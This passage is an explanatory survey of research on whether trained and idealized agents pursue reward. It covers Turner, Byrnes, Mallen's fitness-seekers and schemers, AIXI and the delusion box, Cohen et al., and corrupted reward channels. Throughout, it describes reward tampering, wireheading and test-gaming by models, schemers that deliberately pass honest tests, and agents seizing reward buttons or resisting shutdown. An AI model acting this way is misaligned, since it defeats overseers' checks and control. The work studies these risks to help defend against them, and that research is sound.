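Defenders of the reward-optimizer view argue that a policy that does whatever it expects to bring reward should score at least as well as one that tries to do the task, and better wherever the scoring process makes mistakes. They conclude that training should move an agent toward pursuing reward as its understanding improves. Some existing systems, such as best-of-n sampling and AlphaZero, already search for high predicted reward.

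Some defenders think that people also pursue reward, but do it badly. We eat more sugar and fat than is good for us because these foods are so rewarding, and many of us may avoid drugs only because addiction is a poor way to get reward in the long run. If so, a better planner would pursue reward more consistently than people do.

Turner replies that an agent can't learn from rewards it never receives. Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will converge on the best possible policy, but they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. Under that assumption, if a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, the agent would eventually learn to go there and take it. But real agents leave most actions untried, and an agent that foresees what a drug would do to its goals can avoid it on purpose.

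Critics answer that an agent can find ways to earn reward without doing the task even without exotic exploration, because graders make mistakes on ordinary problems. This seems right for language models. A model that trains on thousands of coding problems will encounter some with faulty tests, and passing those tests will require something other than writing correct code. Turner's point about exploration is stronger for actions such as overwriting the reward in the computer's memory. Few models get the chance to do that in training, so whether they would want to depends on how they generalize from smaller exploits.

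### Byrnes on planners with learned values

The defenders assume that an agent that plans will plan for reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, denies this even for agents with planning built in. The model-based agents he describes can't run the real reward function on an imaginary situation, so they can only learn about it from the rewards they receive. Such an agent scores a plan by its current learned values, and reward updates those values afterward. If the agent valued an outcome at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the update lowers the value of whatever the agent's model associates with the surprise.

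An agent can know that a plan would bring reward and still not want to carry it out. Suppose a cleaning robot values a clean room at 1 and a pressed reward button at 0, because it has never experienced a press. It reads in its manual that pressing the button gives a reward of 10. It can now predict the reward correctly, but its planner still compares 1 with 0, so it cleans. If it then accidentally presses the button, the prediction error is 10. With a step size of 0.2, the button's value rises to 2, and the robot now prefers the button to a clean room. Byrnes makes the same point about cocaine. People become addicted by using it, and although he knows it would cause intense feelings, he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it.

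Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive toward reward, which the agent trades off against its other goals, from a strong drive, where it wants only reward. He expects the weak drive to be common and the strong one to be easy to avoid, because avoiding it only requires that credit go to something other than reward at least once. How much credit reward itself receives depends partly on timing, since updates may favor whatever came just before an unexpected reward, usually an event in the world. It also depends on what the agent learned earlier. A child learns that candy predicts a pleasant result, and much later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. By then candy predicts the result so well that little prediction error is left to make the brain signals desirable. The last row of the trash table shows the same effect. Byrnes concludes that a robot with a remote-control reward button "might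 or might not" want to grab the remote.

Byrnes argues that training on reward would make an agent want reward if the developers made the reward button itself the thing that predicts reward. In *Reward button alignment*, he considers an agent that people train by pressing a button it knows about, much as one might get an animal hooked on a drug. The agent would want the button pressed and would work hard for whoever pressed it. Once it was capable enough, it would want to seize the button and stop people from turning it off, so Byrnes calls the plan terrible. A critic of the proposal observes that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one, so even this agent might not keep the goal its developers gave it as it became more capable.

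Byrnes presents a case for the opposite view in *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*. If a machine gave you cookies whenever some arbitrary condition held, such as a wispy cloud overhead, you would come to want the cookies rather than the clouds, and you would take them straight from the machine if you could. The pessimist in the dialogue expects an AI to treat its reward button the same way. The optimist objects that language models don't seem to behave like this, and cites an experiment in which a model acted as if it was trying to stay harmless rather than to score well in later training. The pessimist disputes that reading. The cookie example assumes part of what it is meant to show, because a person already wants cookies before meeting the machine, and the dispute is about whether an agent comes to want its reward at all.

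### Turner's 2025 revision

Turner (2025), in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, gives up the claim that an agent's computations do not concern reward early in training. He had been picturing a robot that learns everything by reinforcement. The claim does seem to hold for people, who value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Its computations may therefore already concern reward when it receives its first one, and the update could strengthen those computations.

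In the two-weight example, this moves a language model from the first row to the second. Training on many kinds of task may move it further. Suppose an agent trains on five unrelated tasks, each with its own weight, and all five share one reward weight. After one rewarded action in each task, the reward weight has grown to 1.60, while the task weights are between 0.20 and 0.50. Given a choice between reward and any one of the tasks, the agent now picks reward 75% to 80% of the time.

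Turner raised this possibility in 2022 and answered that training also selects, just as strongly, for agents that value the rewarded activities. Different tasks can also share considerations other than reward. A weight for "do what the user asked", for example, would grow exactly as fast as a weight for reward. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that training on human text also gives models an early understanding of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Turner's concession therefore removes an objection to the idea that agents will optimize for reward, but it doesn't show that training favors reward over these other motivations.

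He gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he thought in 2022. Models may have read so often that smart AIs pursue reward that they start to do so themselves. And developers could probably produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward. Byrnes's point about cocaine might not apply for a similar reason, since a model whose values respond to what it reads may want to press the button before it has ever pressed it.

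### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Language models often exploit flaws in their graders, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replies that the usual term, "reward hacking", covers two different things. One is reward optimization, in which the AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers to a set of tests into its code. According to Turner, almost all the reward hacking researchers had observed by 2025 was specification gaming, which he never ruled out in his essay.

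A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward for its own sake. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward as an end or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. Turner cites as evidence for his view an experiment that tried to gradually lead Claude to edit its own reward function, which it almost never did. The result is consistent with that view, but the model could also have rarely noticed the opportunity or learned from other training that tampering is wrong.

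The boundary between tampering with the scoring process and giving it false information is sometimes unclear. In one case raised in response to Turner, an AI that had to minimize a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. We could call this tampering, because the timer helps determine the score. We could also call the timer an input to the scoring process, like a camera pointed at a room, in which case the AI only gave the scorer false information.

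Turner predicts that standard training will not turn a system into a reward optimizer "spontaneously". He would count himself wrong if a credible published result showed a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that met all of these criteria:

- In a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
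- The behavior arises from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward and without finetuning on demonstrations of reward maximization.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward, and does more than find unintended solutions.

These criteria are stricter than his definition. An agent that always gave up the task for a higher posted reward would be a reward optimizer under that definition, but it would not refute the prediction unless it also interfered with the signal. A second forecast is about whether the behavior would also appear in a model that had never read about AI, whether it would persist after researchers removed the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or whether a credible analysis could trace its cause to reinforcement learning alone.

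Some people who replied to the 2025 essay question how much it matters in practice whether a model wants reward or only games its specifications. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so both kinds may cause the same problems. That would change if developers kept training models during deployment. The distinction also affects which precautions are right. Developers would know what a true reward optimizer wanted and could concentrate on protecting the scoring process, but an agent with some other goal might ignore even a perfectly protected reward.

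One reply describes an intermediate case. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes does strange things that training never specifically rewarded, as long as they fit its sense of what counts as solving the task. That sense is closer to what a grader measures than to what a person intended, and can include tampering with test code. The reply's writer doubts that o3 would overwrite its reward if it could, but sees a trend toward agents that pursue something close to reward.

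### Which motivations fit training equally well

The simplest argument from selection is that training selects for reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner rejected this in 2022, using the same example of evolution as Mikulik. He added that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed a more careful version of the argument, the behavioral selection model, which doesn't single out reward.

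In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen explains that the model starts with cognitive patterns, which are goals, habits or other parts of an AI's thinking that can drive its actions. Some patterns lead to actions in training that cause those patterns to survive into the deployed AI. We can find these patterns by tracing an action's consequences. For example, a coding model writes a program, the program passes its tests, the grader assigns a reward, and the update strengthens the pattern behind the action. The pattern then influences the deployed model, and this influence may give the pattern power over later events. A pattern can aim at any point in this sequence and still produce the behavior that training favors.

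If five of 100 coding problems have faulty tests that reject correct programs, a model that only wants to write correct programs passes 95. A model that wants reward finds a way to pass all 100. So does a model that wants to be deployed, and so does one that likes writing correct programs but has learned to hard-code answers whenever a test looks broken. The faulty tests therefore put the intended goal at a disadvantage, but they don't favor wanting reward over the other two motivations. If the tests were perfect, all four models would score the same.

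Mallen sorts the motivations that do best into three families. Fitness-seekers have as their final goal either influence in deployment or something shortly before it in the sequence, such as reward. Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of more ordinary aims and habits, such as flattering users and hard-coding test answers, that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

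Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) extends the discussion, arguing that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several closely related types of AI equally plausible. The table compares these types in their idealized forms. Its last column describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI control of its own training in a sealed environment, and the AI knows that they may not deploy it if it misbehaves.

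| Motivation | What it is after | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward for the current episode | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The return that reinforces its current action | Sets that action's return to the maximum |
| Deployment influence seeker | Influence on what the deployed AI does | Behaves well, to avoid removal |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that deployment would serve | Behaves well, for the sake of that goal |
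| Kludge | Various things that earned reward in training | Depends on its habits |

The return that reinforces an action at step t is the sum of the discounted rewards from then on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case every action has the same return, and an AI that seeks return behaves like one that seeks reward. The two can behave differently if developers also score actions separately. Suppose one way of writing a function gets an approval score of 1 but leaves the code so messy that the next action scores 0, while a tidier way gets 0.8 and lets the next action score 1. An AI that cares only about the credit for its current action takes the first option, while one that cares about the whole episode takes the second, for a total of 1.8 instead of 1.

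Quirks in the training algorithm can even favor a pattern that aims at its own reinforcement over one that aims at reward. PPO limits how far one update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return has no further effect. An AI that wants return should prefer a 10% chance of 50, worth 5 on average, to a certain return of 4. But if 4 is enough to reach the limit, the safe choice gets the full reinforcement every time and the gamble gets it only one time in ten, so a pattern that aimed at its own reinforcement would choose the certain 4. Mallen adds that training might instead produce an AI that still cares about return but has little interest in very large returns.

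All these motivations can produce the same scores, so scores alone don't determine which one training produces. Mallen suggests that training favors simpler motivations, because a single goal that applies in every task gets reinforced in every task. That would make fitness-seekers and schemers more likely than kludges. A schemer also has to keep working out that good scores serve its distant goal, and it may lose that reasoning if training never requires it, which favors fitness-seekers. These arguments are speculative, and Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The networks that researchers have examined in detail often keep a collection of shortcuts alongside more general procedures, as Leela does, which is some evidence for kludges. Mallen also notes that developers can help aligned motivations score almost as well by telling a model during training that exploiting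 the grader is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

The differences matter most for detection. If a reward-seeker trusted an honest test, it would reveal itself, because it doesn't care what happens to it afterward. But it might suspect a trick, and training against the test could teach it to be suspicious. Developers who keep training until the visible reward-seeking disappears may end up with an influence seeker or a schemer, which would deliberately pass the same test. Mallen considers kludges less dangerous because habits tuned to the training tasks are unlikely to combine into a competent plan in a very different situation.

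Mallen also warns that the selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its goals, which he thinks might be the main influence on its motivations. Turner's robot decided against the button through this kind of reflection. Reflection could work against reward-seeking in general, since an AI that wants only reward on the current episode has little reason to preserve that goal for later episodes, while an AI with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to preserve its goal. It is also unclear what "reward" would mean to an AI that completely controlled its own reward process. But reflection need not give an AI the goals its developers intended, and Mallen worries that a fitness-seeker with a small, accidental desire for long-term power might come to act mainly on that desire.

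## Idealized agents that observe their reward

Researchers dispute whether training produces agents that want reward, but theorists can set training aside and define an agent by what it maximizes. They stipulate that the agent wants reward, or something else, and ask what it would do to get it. Real systems only approximate these idealized agents. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) argue that the ideals are worth studying because any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like them, but warn against inferring too much about practical agents from the results.

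### AIXI

The best-known idealized agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed as a model of perfect reinforcement learning. It is a mathematical definition, and no computer could calculate its choices exactly. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept o, which contains an observation of the world and a reward between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write agents of this kind as follows:

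chosen action = argmax_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

The agent takes the action with the highest value v. An action's value is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities ρ. A history's value is the utility u of its latest step, times a weight w that depends on how far ahead that step lies, plus the value of the best action from there. For a reward-maximizing agent such as AIXI, u is the reward in the latest percept. In Ring and Orseau's version, w is 1 up to a fixed horizon and 0 beyond it.

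To get the probabilities, AIXI considers every program that could be generating its percepts and discards those that disagree with its history. A program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so one 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI therefore has to learn what its actions lead to, but its goal is built in.

The formula doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Suppose AIXI controls a heater, and a sensor sends it a reward of 1 for every minute that the room is warm enough. It earns 0.8 per minute on average by heating the room. It could also spend 10 minutes, without earning anything, rewiring the sensor to send 1 permanently. If its horizon is 100 minutes, heating earns 80 and rewiring earns 90, so it rewires the sensor. If its horizon is 20 minutes, heating earns 16 and rewiring only 10. The two plans earn the same amount when the horizon is 50 minutes.

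Researchers call this extreme form of reward tampering wireheading, a term that recalls 1950s experiments in which rats worked for electrical stimulation of their own brains. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel.

### The delusion box

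Ring and Orseau made this possibility explicit by placing a device they call a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The program can rewrite the next percept before the agent receives it. The box passes percepts on unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

A reward-maximizing agent will program the box to output a reward of 1, and it doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it would earn in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in any world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

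P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 by doing the task will use the box by the time it is 67% confident, and one that earns 0.9 will do so by 91%. Doing well at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless the agent already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau then asked whether agents with other aims would use the box. Some of their arguments are informal.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
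|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The reward in its percepts | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, to show itself observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

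The reward-maximizing agent needs to rewrite only its reward, so it can still observe the world through the rest of its percepts. This matters in a second version of the model, where the world can change the agent's code, because an agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose reward only through such a change. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. A wireheading agent would therefore not necessarily be passive. The goal-seeking agent has to replace what it sees, so it could no longer see danger. It might therefore try to make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

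### Utility functions over histories and over the world

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed replacing reward with a utility function over histories. As Everitt and Hutter define it in their 2018 report, such a function assigns a number to an entire sequence of actions and percepts. The sum of discounted rewards is one such function, but a designer could choose another. A delivery robot's utility function might count the parcels that its camera shows arriving and ignore the reward.

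Having a utility function over histories isn't enough to make the delusion box unattractive. The goal-seeking agent has one too, but it depends only on observations, so the agent values fake footage of a delivery as much as a real delivery. A function that also takes actions into account could assign no value to the footage if the agent had first reprogrammed its camera. But the designer would then have to know which sequences of actions amount to tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider this very hard to get right.

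Bill Hibbard's solution is to define utility over the agent's model of the world. An agent that values winning positions in chess would judge a plan to jam its sensor by the position it expects on the board, and jamming the sensor doesn't improve that position. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent has no incentive to delude itself, provided its utility function ignores the state of its own sensors. The agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

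Someone still has to write the utility function, and in terms of whatever internal representation the agent has. That is difficult for an aim like making people happy, and more so if the agent's model is an opaque neural network. Dewey's proposal avoids this step by leaving the agent uncertain about the right utility function and letting it learn. In symbols, such an agent values an action at

V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

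A value-learning agent evaluates an action by considering each history h that the action might lead to. It scores that history with every candidate utility function U, weighting each score by how probable U would be after that history.

### Reward as value and reward as evidence

AIXI values reward itself, but a value-learning agent can treat reward as one source of evidence about something else that it values.

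Two students both study harder after a bad grade. One wants good grades, and the other wants to understand the subject and uses grades to check their progress. As long as the grades are accurate, the students behave alike. If the teacher mixes up two exams and gives each of them an undeserved A, the first student is content, but the second ignores the grade after learning of the mistake.

The same problem arises when an experimenter changes an agent's displayed reward and the agent changes its behavior to match. This shows that the agent has a pointer goal, but not whether it values the signal itself or only trusts it as a guide. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to offer a reward that the agent knows is wrong. Only an agent that values the signal itself will still pursue it.

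The test assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about what the reward is evidence of. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could never be sure that those beliefs are correct.

### The argument that no data can settle what reward means

Suppose staff at a warehouse enter a 1 in a log each time a robot delivers a parcel, and the robot has to work out from the log what it should achieve. It might conclude that deliveries matter and the log keeps track of them. It might also conclude that what matters is the number in the log. Applied to this robot, the argument of Cohen and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

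1. An advanced agent will generate hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. The robot's past data fit both hypotheses, because every delivery came with an entry in the log.
3. The robot therefore gives some probability to the hypothesis that the number itself matters.
4. It has some way to change the number, and it plans far enough ahead to see what it would gain.
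5. It will change the number if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

If the robot considers the two hypotheses equally likely, its options have these values:

| Plan | If deliveries matter | If the number matters | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver 10 parcels | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver nothing and enter 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Deliver 10 parcels, then change the total to 100 | 10 | 100 | 55 |

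The robot prefers faking the score to honest delivery if it gives the number hypothesis a probability above 10%. If it can make its deliveries and also change the total without losing anything, any probability above zero is enough.

As with Friedl and colleagues' weather-reporting AI, more feedback of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. If the staff discovered the fake entry and punished the robot with a score of −100, the penalty would fit two hypotheses, that fake entries are bad because no parcels arrived and that the robot should have prevented the −100. If the robot adopts the second, it has learned to guard the log. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving us none for growing food. An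 agent would need far more capability to do that than to change a log. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen limits the conclusion to AI that could take over the world if it wanted to.

Critics who share Turner's view reject the first premise. They expect that an advanced agent won't hypothesize about where its reward comes from, because it won't be trying to maximize reward. Cohen concedes that an agent could earn a lot of reward at chess just by trying to win, but contrasts this with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. That agent can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to experiment and learn from the score. The critics answer that people do this by starting with some idea of success and revising it for each game. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately optimizing reward.

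A player who uses the score to find out what the game is about and a player who wants points behave the same only while the score is accurate. If a bug awards a million points for standing still, the first may ignore those points, while the second will stand still. So the video games, like Gwern's example of a network that takes in past rewards, show that a versatile agent needs to use reward as information, but not that it values reward. Cohen also argues that an agent that has found reward optimization effective in new games would try it elsewhere and find it effective there too. That depends on how the agent generalizes from training, which he and his critics disagree about.

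The critics also point out that people don't generally pursue the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for example, begins before any experience that could have reinforced it. If innate drives explain why people don't seek reward above all, people are weaker evidence about agents whose goals come only from reinforcement.

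One could also dispute how much weight the robot gives to the number hypothesis. If the robot is 99% sure that deliveries matter, entering 100 without delivering anything is worth 1 on average, compared with 10 for making deliveries. But entering 10,000 would still be worth 100, so strong confidence keeps the robot delivering only if the score has a limit. In practice, tampering would also take time away from deliveries, and the staff might switch the robot off. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including myopia, which would shorten the agent's horizon as in the heater example.

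### Learning a utility function from reward

Treating reward as evidence might seem to remove the incentive to wirehead, since nobody learns more about chess by breaking the scoreboard. Everitt and Hutter show that the simplest version doesn't remove it. Their agent, which they call a value reinforcement learner, takes one action and then receives one reward. It values an action at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

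where the sum runs over states s, rewards r and utility functions u. B contains the agent's beliefs about what will happen, namely which state the action leads to and what reward it will then observe. C contains its beliefs about which utility function is the true one after it has seen that reward.

The agent treats each reward it observes as the true utility of the state, so if it observes r in state s, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to s. The remaining functions all give u(s) = r, so their average does too. The formula therefore reduces to expected reward, and the agent makes the same choices as one that values reward for its own sake.

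In their chess example, the agent can leave the position neutral or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, u₁ with probability 2/3 and u₂ with probability 1/3. Losing is worth −1 under u₁ and 1 under u₂, and the neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose while its sensor is stuck at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 for losing. Only u₂ can explain that observation, so the agent will become certain of u₂ and value the loss at 1. Because it foresees this, it chooses to lose, even though losing is probably wrong, in order to receive evidence for the utility function that is easier to satisfy.

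Everitt and Hutter remove this incentive by allowing only actions that meet a consistency condition. For every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to observing r, and the right side is the probability, under its current beliefs about utility functions, that r is the true utility of the state. When the agent loses with its sensor stuck at 1, the left side for r = 1 is 1 and the right side is 1/3, so the condition rules out the action.

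| Plan | Value without the condition | Value with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the position neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Lose with a working sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose with the sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

For the permitted actions, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it, but it can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there's milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

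One could also drop the condition and tell the agent to maximize utility according to its current beliefs C(u). Over several steps, though, the agent's goal would change each time it learned something. It would then have a reason to prevent that learning, so that its future selves kept working toward its present goal.

In a small simulation with 20 states, a reward maximizer always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only undistorted states. This confirms the mathematics, but a real design would face further problems. The designer has to give the agent beliefs about utility that agree with its predictions of reward whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter offer only tentative ways to do so. The results also cover only a single action. Finally, the agent's candidates might include a utility function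 under which the observed reward is itself what matters. Like the robot's number hypothesis, this function fits every possible reward, distorted or not. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that it could bring wireheading back, but they think its prior probability may be too small to matter.

### Corrupted reward channels

An agent with no wish to deceive itself may still receive false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which can differ in some states. Both wireheading and scoring mistakes count as corruption under this model. In one boat-racing game, for example, a scoring mistake gave an agent more points for circling a lagoon than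 for finishing the race.

Their first result is that no agent is guaranteed to do well if the rewards can be corrupted in any way. Every world has a mirror image in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the original. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. If it earns a true reward of 70 over 100 steps in one, it earns 30 in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false, but it has no better reason to trust the reward for baking cakes.

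Stronger assumptions about the world don't necessarily prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that maximizes its best estimate of true reward. Both can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with 100 such states each can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent that estimates true reward visits every state and settles on the one that looks best given its beliefs. But in another possible world with the same observed rewards, that state is corrupt and has almost no true reward.

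So an agent can have the right attitude to reward and still fail because its evidence is too poor. But these are worst-case results, and an agent with accurate prior beliefs about where its sensors fail could do much better in a typical world.

The problem arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state's false report. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states give false reports and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2q states, the majority report is always correct. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough. One report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory. The agent's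 average regret then falls to zero over time.

This works for faulty sensors because the fault depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. It works less well if the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, since the same mistake may occur in every room.

When better feedback isn't available, random choice can limit the damage. A quantilizer picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common enough, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The guarantee requires many more good states than corrupt ones. Ordinary random exploration doesn't provide this guarantee, because a corrupt state may be easy to reach in many different ways.

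### Rewards the agent never perceives

All of these agents receive a reward signal, even if some distrust it. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy studies agents that don't receive one. She compares them to Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice wants to save that person even though she will probably never see the result.

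If nothing the agent could observe has any bearing on the reward, it can't learn what to do. Kosoy gives an example with two hypotheses that call for opposite actions and that no experiment could tell apart. She therefore requires the reward to depend only on differences that some experiment could detect. She proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward at the moment the experiment began. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight might see which balls are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. It can find out by testing a few balls, and then sort the rest by color.

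Experiments can ruin what an agent is trying to make. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips works levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but opening the shutter makes the machinery move wildly and ruins whatever the agent has made. An agent that valued the sight of paperclips would want the shutter open. Kosoy's agent opens it occasionally while learning how the levers work, then keeps it closed so that the paperclips survive. She also proves that, in settings without irreversible mistakes, there is a limit on how much an agent loses by having to learn this way.

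Without a reward signal, the agent has no number to fake, but it can still be deluded in some ways. The reward still depends on what experiments would show, so a forgery that passed every experiment the agent could ever run would earn the same reward as the real outcome. The agent's destruction causes a related problem. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet to save its client, but a destroyed robot can't run experiments, so in the simplest version of Kosoy's setting, every outcome after its destruction has the same reward, whether or not the client survives.

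## Trained agents that receive their reward as an input

An idealized agent's goal is part of its definition, but researchers have to run experiments to learn what a trained agent pursues. If the agent can see its reward, a simple experiment is to change the reward it sees. Hubinger proposed this test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. The agent is shown its previous reward during training, and the experimenter then replaces it with a false one.

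### Changing the displayed reward

Suppose an agent in a small maze gets a reward of 1 for each green gem it collects and 0 for each yellow one, and its observations include its reward from the previous step. After training, the developers freeze its weights and change the number it sees to 1 after a yellow gem and 0 after a green one. The agent might keep collecting green gems, or it might switch to yellow ones.

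Hubinger relates these outcomes to three ways that training could give an agent a goal, which he and his coauthors described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training might write the goal into the weights, making it an internalized goal. Alternatively, the agent might build a model of the world that includes whatever its developers reward, and training might give it a pointer goal directed at that part of the model. In the paper's terms, an agent with a pointer goal is "corrigible" if following the signal is what it ultimately wants. It is "deceptive" if it has some other goal and follows the signal because it expects that further training would change or replace an agent that scored badly.

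| Goal | Display now favors yellow gems | Same change, and the agent is sure that nobody will retrain or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Internalized: collect green gems | Green gems, or poor results with both colors | The same |
| Pointer, held sincerely | Yellow gems | Yellow gems |
| Pointer, held as a means to another goal | Yellow gems | Whatever the other goal requires |

Changing the display can distinguish internalized goals from pointer goals, but not the two kinds of pointer goal from each other. Doing that would also require changing what the agent believes about its own training. A small maze agent probably has no such beliefs, so the last row matters mainly for more capable systems.

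One reader of the proposal questioned the distinction, since an agent represents every goal internally and most goals concern things outside it. Green gems, for example, are as much a part of the environment as the display is. The distinction depends on whether redirecting the agent requires changing the display or changing the agent's weights. Hubinger admits that this is hard to formalize and expects agents to differ by degree, so his test measures how closely an agent follows the new reward.

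He also proposes comparisons with two agents. One never sees its reward, so its goal cannot refer to a reward signal. Its performance shows how well an agent can do with an internalized goal alone. The other sees the reward for each available action before it chooses.

This last comparison is useful because an agent could have a pointer goal and still fail to follow the signal. In the gem maze, the display shows only the reward for what the agent has just done. If green gems always earned reward in training, the agent never had to look for an alternative, so it might keep collecting them despite seeing zeros and never discover that yellow gems now earn it. An experimenter could easily mistake this for an internalized goal. An agent that sees both rewards in advance only has to pick the larger. The comparison is imperfect because a posted reward is so easy to use that training may be more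 likely to produce a pointer goal.

The agent also needs memory to track its return over several steps, so Hubinger recommends a recurrent network or a transformer. As extensions, he suggests adding noise to the display or passing the reward through a randomly initialized neural network before the agent sees it. To use the signal, the agent would then have to average out the noise or learn to decode the network's output. Researchers could test how easy to use a reward display must be before training makes an agent depend on it.

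### A video game with its score on the screen

Nobody appears to have published results from exactly this test. The closest experiment comes from research on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) made such maps for an agent that plays Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the score at the edge of the screen as strongly as the player's own figure. The agent could see its reward in the on-screen score, although its designers had not set out to show it.

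To find out what the agent did with the score, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number and left the rest of the game alone. They tried four versions:

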